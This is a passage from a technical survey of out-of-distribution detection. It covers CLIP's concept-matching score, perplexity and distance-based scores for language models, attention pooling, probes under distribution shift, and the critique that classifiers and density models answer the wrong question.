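The most informative check uses differences that the hospital already records, such as scanner, patient position or sex. For each one, the hospital can train a linear classifier to predict it from h and test the classifier on other patients. It can also use images from one scanner as the reference and measure how well the distance score detects images from another. If the classifier identifies the scanner with an AUROC of 0.95 but the distance score reaches only 0.52, the representation contains information about the scanner,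 and a different score might detect the change. If the classifier is also near 0.5, the hospital should try a more flexible one, because a linear classifier can miss a curved pattern. If that fails too, this layer probably cannot reveal a change of scanner, and the hospital should monitor an earlier layer, another model or the scanner records.

To test for new classes, the hospital can leave one disease out of the reference data and measure how often the distance score flags it. This test is too easy if the network already learned to separate that disease from the others during training. It is more realistic for a frozen model that has never seen the hospital's labels. Artificial changes to brightness, blur or cropping can cover conditions missing from the records, but a detector that passes those tests may still miss changes nobody simulated.

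## Image–text models and language models

The chest X-ray classifier's head has one row of weights per diagnosis, and those rows stay the same for every image. CLIP instead builds its classifier from class names that the user supplies as text, so changing the names makes a new classifier without any training. A language model has a fixed head, but its classes are tokens, so no single probability covers a whole answer. Both kinds of model therefore need new definitions of output scores and representation scores.

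### Maximum concept matching

CLIP combines an image encoder and a text encoder, which its developers trained together on 400 million captioned images so that an image and its caption would have similar vectors. To classify an image, the user writes a prompt for each class, such as "this is a photo of a dog". Let u be the image's vector and t_k the vector of the prompt for class k, both scaled to length 1. The score for class k is their cosine similarity:

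s_k = u · t_k

This has the same form as z = Wh + b, with the text vectors as the rows of W and no bias.

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, apply softmax to these similarities and take the largest result. They call the score maximum concept matching (MCM):

MCM = max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

Here τ is the temperature, which they usually set to 1. As Liang and colleagues note, the calculation is the same as for MSP. But in CLIP each logit also measures a distance. For vectors of length 1, ‖u − t_k‖² = 2 − 2s_k. Substituting for s_k and cancelling the constant gives

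MCM = max_k exp(−‖u − t_k‖²/(2τ)) / Σ_j exp(−‖u − t_j‖²/(2τ))

MCM is therefore an output score computed entirely from similarities between embeddings. The class prompts replace reference images, but the developer still needs some familiar images to set the threshold.

Softmax uses only the differences between these distances, so an image equally far from all K prompts gets a score of 1/K, whether that distance is large or small. Like the X-ray classifier's head, MCM also ignores most directions. If a hospital uses three diagnoses as prompts with CLIP-B/16, whose vectors have 512 dimensions, at least 509 directions have no effect on the score. If a new scanner changed the image vectors only in those directions, a distance between image vectors could detect the change, but MCM could not. Ming and colleagues tested MCM on images from unfamiliar classes, so their results are weak evidence of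 how well it detects changes like a new scanner.

### Why a high temperature helps CLIP

CLIP's cosine similarities fall in a narrow range, so the temperature has a large effect on the softmax outputs. The table shows three invented images and a list of 100 classes.

| Image | Largest cosine | Other cosines | MCM, τ = 0.01 | MCM, τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog of a clear breed | 0.27 | all 0.12 | 0.99997 | 0.01160 |
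| Dog that fits two breeds | 0.27 | one 0.27, the rest 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.01158 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0.29 | all 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.01051 |

The largest cosine alone ranks the unfamiliar object as the most normal of the three. A temperature of τ = 0.01 ranks it above the second dog, because the second dog's two good matches split the probability. Only τ = 1 ranks both dogs above it. The scores at τ = 1 are all close to 1/100, but detection depends only on their order.

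Cosine similarities differ so little between classes that τ = 1 acts as a very high temperature, so MCM ranks images in almost the same order as LogitGap computed over all classes.

Ming and colleagues argue that softmax has a different effect in CLIP than in an ordinary classifier. Cross-entropy training already pushes the ordinary classifier's correct logit far above the others, and softmax can then exaggerate the model's confidence. CLIP's contrastive training leaves an unfamiliar image with similar cosines for all classes, and softmax makes the difference from familiar images clearer.

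They also prove that MCM accepts no more OOD images than the largest cosine does, provided that τ exceeds

T = λ(K − 1)(λ₀ + δ − s₂) / (Kλ − 1)

Here λ and λ₀ are the thresholds for MCM and for the largest cosine, and s₂ is an OOD image's second-largest cosine. The proof assumes that, for every OOD image, s₂ exceeds the cosines of the classes below the top one by less than δ on average. Ming and colleagues estimate λ = 0.011, λ₀ = 0.26, δ = 0.03 and s₂ = 0.23, with 100 ImageNet classes as the reference and iNaturalist as the OOD data. These values give T = 0.65, so τ = 1 satisfies the condition. But the result is sensitive to rounding in λ, because Kλ − 1 is close to zero. A threshold of 0.0106, which also rounds to 0.011, would give T = 1.05, and τ = 1 would no longer satisfy the condition.

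MCM applies softmax to the cosine similarities between an image and the class names. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the reference, softmax lowered the average FPR@95 over four OOD datasets from 69.1% to 42.7%. It made detection slightly worse when the reference was 37 breeds of cats and dogs, where MCM accepted 1.70% of OOD images and the largest cosine without softmax accepted 0.14%.

### Text or images as the reference

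Instead of comparing an image with text, a developer can compare it with other images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use both kinds of distance to grade how far their OOD datasets lie from the training data:

d_image = 1 − max_c u · μ_c

d_text = 1 − max_c u · t_c

The two formulas differ only in the prototype for each class, which is an average image vector μ_c in the first and a text vector t_c in the second.

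Ming and colleagues compared MCM with several scores that require labelled images, all on CLIP-B/16 with ImageNet as the reference. The trained head in the table is a linear layer fitted to CLIP's frozen image features.

| Score | Requires | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest cosine | class names | 69.1% | 0.836 |
| MCM | class names | 42.7% | 0.908 |
| Mahalanobis distance between images | labelled images | not reported | 0.731 |
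| MSP from a trained head | labelled images | 59.9% | 0.820 |
| Energy from a trained head | labelled images | 35.9% | 0.923 |

"Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations" concludes that image–text features work better than image features alone. On a harder test, with ten ImageNet classes as the reference and 20 similar ones as OOD data (wolves instead of dogs, for example), MCM accepted 5.0% of OOD images and Mahalanobis distance 78.3%.

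The conclusion holds against plain Mahalanobis distance, a weak baseline that relative Mahalanobis distance had already beaten on CLIP. But energy from the trained head, which also uses only image features when scoring, beat MCM. Plain Mahalanobis distance also beat MCM on Waterbirds, where the OOD images share a background with the familiar ones but show a different object, such as a boat on water instead of a bird. It accepted 2.2% of these OOD images, compared with 5.9% for MCM and 39.6% for MSP from a fine-tuned model.

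More recent results do not settle the ranking. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (2025) also finds image–text detection superior to image-only methods, but figures from two other 2025 papers favour an image-only method on the NINCO images. *ClusterMine* (2025) tested a much larger CLIP model, ViT-H, and found that the maximum logit, which ranks images in the same order as the largest cosine, wrongly accepted 58.0% of NINCO images. Müller and Hein's normalised Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 42.9% on average across 44 ImageNet models. The gap reflects the different models and training data as well as the score, since the distance needed labelled ImageNet images while CLIP needed only class names.

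Results also vary widely with the test images. In *ClusterMine*, the maximum logit had an average FPR@95 of 45.2% over six OOD datasets, ranging from 35.5% on OpenImage-O to 58.0% on NINCO. On CLIP-B/16, MCM accepted 42.7% of OOD images in tests by Ming and colleagues and 78.8% in tests by Liang and colleagues, who used harder datasets.

*Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a reason why class names alone may not be enough for out-of-distribution detection. CLIP puts images and text in the same space, but their vectors differ systematically. The paper proves that a text vector cannot match the best image-based prototype if part of the text vector lies outside the subspace that image vectors occupy.

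That outside part adds nothing to the cosine with any image, but it accounts for some of the text vector's length. Suppose the part inside the subspace has length 0.30 for the "dog" prompt and 0.20 for the "cat" prompt. No image can then have a cosine above 0.20 with the cat prompt, so a shared threshold would reject more cats than dogs. A developer can check for this by comparing the classes' false-alarm rates on a few familiar images.

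The wording of the prompts also affects detection. Averaging the text vectors of five prompts per class, including "a blurry photo of a" and "a photo of many", lowered MCM's average FPR@95 on the larger CLIP-L/14 from 38.2% to 35.2%. Using 80 prompts was slightly worse than using five. The vectors are averaged in advance, so this adds no time to processing each image.

Developers can also add prompts for unwanted images and measure how much probability those prompts receive. For example, a hospital could add "a knee X-ray" to its three diagnoses. Ming and colleagues object that developers rarely know the unfamiliar classes in advance. The method can still work for mistakes that a hospital expects, but it isn't guaranteed to catch others.

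### Perplexity and token entropy

A language model applies softmax once for every token. To get one output score for a text, the usual method is to average over its tokens. For a text with tokens x_1 to x_N, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}))

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens in a sequence, its perplexity is 2.8. Its average uncertainty per token is equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

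Input perplexity measures how predictable the user's text is, and output perplexity measures how predictable the model's answer is, given that text. If the model always picks the most probable token, output perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the MSPs.

Next-token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability before the next token appears:

H_i = −Σ_v P(v | x_1, …, x_{i−1}) log P(v | x_1, …, x_{i−1})

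The sum covers every token v in the vocabulary, and averaging H_i over the text gives a single score. If the model gives "pneumonia" a probability of 0.99 and "bronchitis" a probability of 0.01, the entropy is 0.06 whichever word follows. Perplexity instead uses −log P of the word that follows, which is 0.01 for "pneumonia" and 4.6 for "bronchitis". A surprising word raises perplexity directly, but it affects entropy only by changing the predictions for later words.

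Both scores measure how predictable a text is, which differs from how similar it is to the training data. A parts list in a format absent from the training data may become easy to predict after a few lines. If each later token has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of those tokens is only 1.1. One rare word can also make an ordinary text look abnormal. A 20-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.0. If one of those tokens is instead part of a rare drug name, with a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises to 3.9.

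Input perplexity contains some information about the pretraining data. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this on OLMo, a family of language models with a public pretraining corpus, and found that statements whose word sequences were rarer in the corpus tended to have higher perplexity. This supports using input perplexity when the corpus is secret, but only to measure distance from the pretraining data. A hospital's own reports could all have high perplexity because of their specialised vocabulary and yet be normal for that hospital.

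### From hidden states to one vector

A language model also produces a vector of activations, called a hidden state, for every token. To use a distance score, the developer must first combine these vectors into one, a step called pooling. The simplest method takes their mean:

h = (1/N) Σ_i h_i

The encoder–decoder models used for translation provide two such vectors. The encoder's hidden states represent the input, and the decoder's represent the output it generates. Most current chat models have only a decoder, in which each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Developers therefore often use the final token's hidden state, which can contain information from the whole text.

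Text length can distort distances between mean hidden states. If tokens were independent, the mean of 100 hidden states would have four times the variance of the mean of 400. Ordinary 100-token reports would then have about four times the usual squared distance from a Gaussian fitted to 400-token reports. Real tokens are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but a developer should check whether short texts cause most of the false alarms.

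### Summaries and translations

Later work on generated text builds on a comparison by Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on XSUM, a set of BBC articles with short summaries, then tested it on articles from other publishers and on online conversations.

Without class labels, they could fit only a single Gaussian to the mean hidden states of 10,000 XSUM examples. For the relative distance, they fitted the second Gaussian to 10,000 documents from C4, a broad collection of web pages, rather than to the reference data. The score therefore measures whether a text looks more like XSUM's BBC articles than like general web text. The table gives the AUROC for detecting each OOD dataset.

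| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit | ForumSum | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input, relative | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output, Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output, relative | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |

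Perplexity did worse than chance on CNN/DailyMail, because the model's summaries of those articles had lower perplexity than its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was to output "All images are copyrighted", a stock sentence that can be very predictable but is useless as a summary.

Ren and colleagues also trained a logistic regression to separate the hidden states of XSUM examples from those of C4 documents. It reached an AUROC of 0.997 on CNN/DailyMail when applied to the inputs. However, it gave similar scores to news from other publishers and casual conversations, whereas relative distance placed the news between XSUM's BBC articles and the conversations. That ordering helps a developer who wants to keep summarising unfamiliar newspapers but reject chat logs.

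In translation from English to French, output perplexity had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.66 across nine test sets. Relative distance on the inputs reached 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of them but only 0.39 on legal texts. No other method detected the legal texts reliably either. The legal texts shared more individual words with the training data than any other test set did, and the model translated them well. Calling them OOD because they come from a different collection may overstate how unfamiliar they are.

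Ren and colleagues then tested whether the scores could predict output quality. For summaries, they compared each score's ranking with human ratings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On BBC articles alone, perplexity reached 0.256 and relative distance on the outputs 0.053. When they merged the familiar and OOD datasets, perplexity reached 0.300 and relative distance 0.385. Adding the two scores' percentile ranks gave 0.415.

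The correlation on the merged datasets overstates how well relative distance judges individual summaries. Summaries of conversations were worse on average, so a score that only distinguishes conversations from other texts will partly predict quality. The low correlation on BBC articles suggests that much of the improvement came from such differences between datasets. Perplexity also did poorly on SAMSum's dialogues, with a correlation of only 0.068.

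For translation, perplexity predicted quality better than relative distance even on the merged data. Its correlation with quality was 0.286, compared with 0.195 for the input distance. When a system withheld the translations it ranked lowest, ranking by perplexity worked better until it withheld about 65% of all translations, and ranking by distance worked better beyond that.

### What averaging loses

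*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows that mean pooling can hide an anomaly completely. In its example, each text has two tokens, each represented by a two-dimensional vector. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). Unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text have a mean near (0, 0), so no distance computed from the mean can separate them.

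Attention pooling replaces the equal weights with weights that depend on each token's similarity to a learned vector q, called a query:

a_i = exp(β q · h_i) / Σ_j exp(β q · h_j)

h(q) = Σ_i a_i h_i

The constant β controls how strongly the weights favour similar tokens. With q = (1, 1) and β = 1, the familiar text's tokens have similarities of 2 and −2 to the query, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02. The pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96), and its product with q is 1.93. In the unfamiliar text, both similarities are zero, so the weights are equal and the product is zero, far enough from 1.93 that the two texts are now easy to separate.

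AP-OOD uses M queries and adds up the squared differences between the text and the reference data:

d² = Σ_j (q_j · h(q_j) − q_j · r(q_j))²

where r(q_j) is the result of pooling all the reference tokens with the same query. If β is zero, every token gets equal weight. With as many queries as dimensions, the formula then reduces to a Mahalanobis distance.

Hofmann and colleagues choose the queries by minimising the average d² over the reference texts minus Σ_j log ‖q_j‖². Without the second term, shrinking every query to zero would make all distances zero. Training leaves the language model frozen and requires no OOD texts, although including some can improve the detector further.

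They repeated Ren and colleagues' tests on four summarisation datasets and eight translation datasets. They also included Deep SVDD, which trains a small network to map reference data close to a single point. The table gives the averages.

| Score | Summaries, FPR@95 | Summaries, AUROC | Translation, FPR@95 | Translation, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 63.2% | 0.64 | 77.1% | 0.72 |
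| Output entropy | 56.3% | 0.79 | 77.9% | 0.69 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 39.7% | 0.88 | 80.5% | 0.71 |
| Input, nearest neighbours | 60.6% | 0.80 | 80.3% | 0.71 |
| Input, Deep SVDD | 27.8% | 0.92 | 83.1% | 0.70 |
| Input, AP-OOD | 4.7% | 0.99 | 75.3% | 0.75 |
| Output, AP-OOD | 16.3% | 0.96 | 70.4% | 0.77 |

The largest improvement was on CNN/DailyMail, where Mahalanobis distance on the inputs classified 92.2% of articles as normal and AP-OOD classified 12.9% as normal. AP-OOD had about as many parameters as the covariance matrix, so its size does not explain the gain. It takes longer to compute than Mahalanobis distance but much less time than running the encoder.

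In translation, even AP-OOD accepted 70% of unfamiliar texts, and perplexity was competitive with the other distances. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity was competitive because a source sentence has few correct translations, so high perplexity is more likely to mean that the text is unfamiliar. In summarization, perplexity can be high even for a familiar article because the article has many acceptable summaries.

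Differences in how the two teams trained their translation models may also affect how well perplexity detects shift. Ren and colleagues report an AUROC for perplexity of 0.34 on technical IT texts and 0.36 on subtitles, while Hofmann and colleagues report 0.91 on both. Both teams trained a base-size Transformer on the same English–French data, but one trained for 2 million steps and the other for 100,000. Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that perplexity will work equally well on two models with the same architecture and training data.

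The best place to measure distance also varied by task and study. Ren and colleagues found that outputs worked better for summarization and inputs for translation, while AP-OOD reported the opposite for both.

Hofmann and colleagues also ran AP-OOD on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model, but they caution that large language models pose further problems. The training data for these models are often secret and so broad that unfamiliar text is hard to find. The models are also trained in several stages, so it isn't clear which data should define normal text.

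### Do trained probes survive shift?

Some researchers look for signs of error in a hidden state h by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from h. The probe learns from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, and responds to the directions that separate them. A score based on distance to reference data instead measures how typical h is, and needs no labels for truth. A linear probe can miss the same kinds of movement in h that a softmax head misses.

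Haller and colleagues tested whether true and false statements can still be told apart from h when the wording becomes unusual. They used ten language models and statements from four datasets, which they altered with typos, extra punctuation, negation, translation into French or Spanish, or the inverted word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda. They trained new probes on each altered version, so any fall in performance cannot be explained by probes failing to transfer from the original wording.

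On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe, a small neural network and P(True) all reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on a set of simple factual statements. P(True) is an output score computed by asking the model whether a statement is true and comparing the probabilities of the two answers. Performance fell as average perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the neural network and −0.64 for P(True). The probe and the neural network, which use internal signals, therefore weakened more slowly than the output score.

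The decline also appeared when the researchers kept only exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form. Its size varied greatly between models. With the neural-network probe, the slope was −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B and −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B.

Perplexity did not reliably predict these failures. Translating the statements barely raised perplexity but reduced the neural-network probe's performance more than the other changes did. The reported slopes relate averages for whole sets of statements, so they don't show that perplexity predicts which individual statements a probe will misjudge. Some of the changes, such as heavy punctuation noise, are unlikely in ordinary use.

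Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, tested a probe without retraining it. Each prompt contained eight noun-action pairs, distracting text and a question about which action belonged to one of the nouns. The pairs were random, so the model had to use the prompt rather than facts from pretraining. The probe's task was to identify the correct action from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

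When the model was wrong, the probe identified the correct action 32.1% of the time across 14 models, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing among the eight actions. A confident probe therefore doesn't mean that the model's answer is right, and on its own the probe's confidence detected errors no better than the model's confidence. Ravulapalli and colleagues instead scored each answer by the probe's confidence, making the score negative when the probe disagreed with the model. Across 16 models, this raised the AUROC for detecting errors by 0.079 over the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two largest logits.

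The frozen probe's disagreement score also beat the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the style of the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. It did so for all six models under each of the three shifts, by a mean of 0.100 AUROC (95% interval 0.065 to 0.136), compared with 0.120 for the same models without a shift. When two changes occurred together, the average advantage fell to about 0.07, and on one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, the probe did worse than the model's confidence.

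The comparison would be stronger with entropy as the baseline. Without a shift, the disagreement score beat entropy by only 0.025, and the 95% interval included zero. The results under shift compare the probe only with the gap between the two largest logits. The task is also artificial, with one-word answers and a known list of possible actions.

The two studies can both be right, because Haller and colleagues measured how well a probe performs, while Ravulapalli and colleagues measured how much better it performs than the model's confidence. If shift weakens the output score more than the probe, as it did on Llama 3.1 8B's factual statements, the probe's advantage can persist or grow even as both become less accurate. The studies also test different abilities, since one concerns facts learned in pretraining and the other uses information supplied in the prompt.

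## The objection that both signals answer the wrong question

Most research on output and representation scores tries to improve the scores. *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that better scores cannot solve the problem, because a classifier trained only on known classes lacks the information that OOD detection needs. An extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also covers models of the data's density.

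### The argument step by step

1. A classifier trained only on known classes learns features that separate those classes. It has no reason to learn what separates them from everything else.
2. An output score measures how unsure the classifier is about which known label applies.
3. A representation score measures how far an input's features lie from those of the reference data.
4. An input from another distribution can have a confident label and typical features, while an input from the reference distribution can have an ambiguous label or rare features.
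5. Data from the known classes do not show which differences will matter later, so no scoring rule based on those data alone can remove the resulting errors.

Li and colleagues give the example of a network trained to separate cars from trucks. It may confidently label a dog a truck if the dog shares a feature that trucks have and cars lack. Dogs and trucks are easy to tell apart, but nothing in the training required the network to do so. When Li and colleagues trained a small network, LeNet-5, on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10, its confidence on dogs overlapped completely with its confidence on trucks.

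The claims about what each score measures are hard to dispute, and the three-dimensional example already included both kinds of failure. How much these failures matter depends on how often they occur in real models and whether broader training reduces them.

### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Label uncertainty is doubt about which known class is correct, while OOD uncertainty is doubt about whether the input came from the reference distribution. An output score detects OOD inputs only to the extent that the two rise together.

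Li and colleagues tested this with 14 image models, using ImageNet as the reference data. The OOD data were iNaturalist, texture photographs and ImageNet-OOD, which contains ImageNet-21k images from classes that do not overlap with ImageNet's. MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and maximum logit, entropy and energy each averaged more than 60%. MSP accepted 83.2% of ImageNet-OOD images on a ResNet-18, but 48.0% of the textures on the largest DINOv2 model. A random score would accept 95%, so output scores contain some information about shift, though they did little better than chance on the "striped" class of textures.

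Ambiguous images from the reference data cause the opposite error, a false alarm. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and human annotators have recorded which ones. Li and colleagues found that models were much less certain about these images than about other ImageNet images. When they used only the ambiguous images as the normal data, output scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In a hospital, an X-ray that shows both pneumonia and an effusion could trigger the same error.

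Two later studies found the same confusion when models misclassify familiar images. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared ResNet-50 models and found that detectors separated OOD images less well from misclassified familiar images than from correctly classified ones, with a gap of roughly 10%. The gap was largest for scores computed directly from the model's output. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on mislabelled data and found that low-confidence errors on familiar images had energies similar to those of OOD images.

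Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned on Multi-NLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The model labels each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither, and its accuracy was 96.3%. The four output scores accepted 95.0% to 95.7% of pairs from SNLI, which come from image captions, so they did no better than chance. For QNLI, which uses questions and Wikipedia text, the paper's results table gives acceptance rates of 82.6% to 88.4%, but its main text gives more than 92%.

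The SNLI result is weaker evidence of a safety problem than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so a model could be both confident and correct on image captions. Li and colleagues point out that developers often want a model to cope with this kind of change. Image networks, for example, are designed to give the same answer when an object moves within the frame. Expecting their outputs to reveal the movement conflicts with that design.

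Some researchers try to isolate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data to determine the right model. They train several models, or estimate a distribution over one model's weights, and measure how much the predictions disagree. Li and colleagues object that this disagreement is still about which known label is correct. It would vanish with unlimited data from the known classes, although OOD inputs would still exist. When they fitted a Bayesian output layer to ResNet-18 features for airplanes, dogs and trucks, OOD detection got worse as they added training data.

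This objection is most convincing for small models like that output layer, because enough data determines their weights. Large networks can agree on all the familiar data and still disagree on unfamiliar data, so their disagreement can remain useful even with more data.

### What an oracle finds in the features

To find out how well a representation could separate ImageNet from OOD data, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from ImageNet and an OOD dataset, then tested it on new examples of each. They call this classifier an oracle because an ordinary detector has no OOD examples to learn from. The features came from two ResNets and two ViTs trained on ImageNet.

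They used the oracle to divide the errors of Mahalanobis distance by cause. They attribute the oracle's own shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1 to **indistinguishable features**, meaning that familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same representation. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder OOD datasets from ImageNet.

A second source of error is **irrelevant features**, directions that add noise to the distance without helping to detect the shift. Li and colleagues measured their effect by computing the principal components of the familiar and OOD features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC, and recomputed the distance. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two ViTs, it closed nearly all the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM, which are designed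 to reduce the same noise using only reference data, improved little or not at all on plain Mahalanobis distance for these ViTs.

The useful components also differed between OOD datasets. On ViT-S/16, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that dataset but made detection of textures and iNaturalist much worse.

Li and colleagues' clearest example of indistinguishable features is a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10. The model was 95% accurate, but it showed feature collapse: its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

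The oracle is a linear classifier, so its remaining error may not be irreducible for every representation score, although Li and colleagues say it is. Suppose a feature is close to 0 for familiar inputs, close to −5 for half of the unfamiliar inputs, and close to 5 for the other half. A linear classifier does no better than chance on this feature, while the distance from 0 separates the groups almost perfectly. The oracle also uses only the layer before the head, and an earlier layer may preserve more information. Its remaining error is therefore an estimate of the error that linear classifiers cannot avoid when they use that one layer.

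### Why a distance cannot choose the useful directions

The irrelevant-feature problem follows from how Mahalanobis distance works. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) considers familiar and OOD data with different means and the same covariance. The detector's AUROC then depends on how many standard deviations apart the means are, not on the direction of the difference. A detector fitted only to familiar data has no information about the OOD mean, so it cannot give more weight to the direction that matters.

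Keeping only some directions can make one shift easier to detect but hide another. In the earlier example, where one of 768 directions shifts by three standard deviations, Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.56, while a score that uses only the shifted direction reaches 0.98. If a developer keeps 32 directions, the AUROC rises to about 0.76 when they include the shifted direction and falls to 0.5 when they don't.

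### Why a good density model can be a poor detector

A density model estimates how common each input is under the reference distribution. It seems to avoid the problems of a classifier, because it models the data directly and does not depend on labels. Li and colleagues argue that it still leaves out half of the comparison. Let p(x) be the density of the reference data, q(x) the density of the OOD data and π the share of inputs that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

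P(OOD | x) = πq(x) / (πq(x) + (1 − π)p(x))

For a fixed π, this probability depends only on the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x). A low p(x) does not suggest an OOD input if q(x) is even lower.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with reference data from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data from N(2, 1). The likelihood ratio is

q(x)/p(x) = exp(2x − 2)

The points −3 and 3 have the same density under the reference distribution, so a density-based method gives them the same score. But the ratio of OOD density to reference density is 0.0003 at −3 and about 55 at 3. If 1% of inputs are OOD, an input at 3 has a 36% chance of being OOD, while an input at −3 is almost certainly in-distribution.

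Suppose a developer models the reference data as N(μ, 1) and flags inputs with low density. The best fit, μ = 0, is not the best detector. The table also covers the case where the OOD data come from N(−2, 1) instead. The second column gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the reference data, which is zero for a perfect fit.

| Model's mean, μ | Divergence | AUROC, OOD at 2 | AUROC, OOD at −2 |
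|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| towards −∞ | unlimited | 0.921 | 0.079 |

As μ falls, the score increasingly ranks inputs by x, as the likelihood ratio does. The model that fits the reference data worst is therefore the best at detecting OOD data on the right. But as the last column shows, a badly fitted model helps only if the developer already knows which side the OOD data will be on, a limitation that Li and colleagues do not discuss. The accurate model performs moderately and equally well on both sides, which is a reasonable compromise when the side is unknown.

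Even the likelihood ratio does not reach an AUROC of 1 here, because the two distributions overlap. At the threshold that accepts 95% of the reference data, it also accepts 36% of the OOD data. A high FPR@95 alone therefore does not show that a score measures the wrong thing.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives a general condition for learning to detect OOD inputs. Some classifier must achieve the lowest possible error on both familiar and OOD inputs at the same time. No classifier can do this where the distributions overlap, because accepting an input there is right for one group and wrong for the other. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) also concludes that perfect detection is impossible in such cases, but finds that several other negative results become positive under a weaker, non-uniform standard of learning.

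Li and colleagues found similar conflicts between fit and detection in neural networks. They started with the Gaussian model behind Mahalanobis distance, fitted to ResNet-50 features, and gradually replaced its covariance with the identity matrix. As the model's fit to ImageNet worsened, its AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. They also trained several sizes of RealNVP, a generative model, on photographs of faces. Models that fitted the faces better did not consistently detect CIFAR-10 images better. The Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet, detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

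Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, also defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method, not just a repair for density scores. But the ratio requires q(x), and a detector for unknown shifts has no data to estimate it from. If q(x) is assumed to be constant, ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by low density. Sun and colleagues made nearly the same assumption in their proof for nearest-neighbour distance. Representation scores can therefore be treated as answers to the right question under a crude guess about the OOD data. That guess also depends on how the data are measured, because a distribution that is uniform over pixel brightness is not uniform over the logarithm of brightness.

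### Whether larger models escape the objection

The argument's first step concerns classifiers trained only on the known classes. Foundation models learn from much broader data, so they may preserve differences that such a classifier would discard.

Li and colleagues tested 12 models of increasing size and found that detection improved slowly with scale. Even the largest, a ViT-G/14 trained with DINOv2, had more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, as measured by the linear oracle. On every model, the best of six ordinary scores performed worse than the oracle. Selecting the right components for Mahalanobis distance recovered much of the difference, so the large models still contained useful information that the ordinary scores did not use.

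Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) report larger gains in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They fitted one Gaussian, without class labels, to the frozen features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. With 200 ImageNet classes as the reference and SSB-Hard and NINCO as the OOD data, average AUROC rose from 0.707 for the small model to 0.797 for the base model and 0.887 for the large one. When they applied the same method to Qwen3 language models, AUROC on unfamiliar requests to a virtual assistant rose from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion. On a second language test, AUROC rose only from 0.939 to 0.951.

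Barkley and colleagues also compared this distance with ReSCOPED, a detector that uses a small diffusion model to measure the local shape of the reference distribution. On the ImageNet tests, the difference between the two detectors shrank from 0.093 with the small DINOv3 to 0.005 with the large one. A better representation can therefore matter more than the choice between two detectors. But the small difference does not show that both are near the limit, since neither is fitted on OOD examples and both could miss the same signal.

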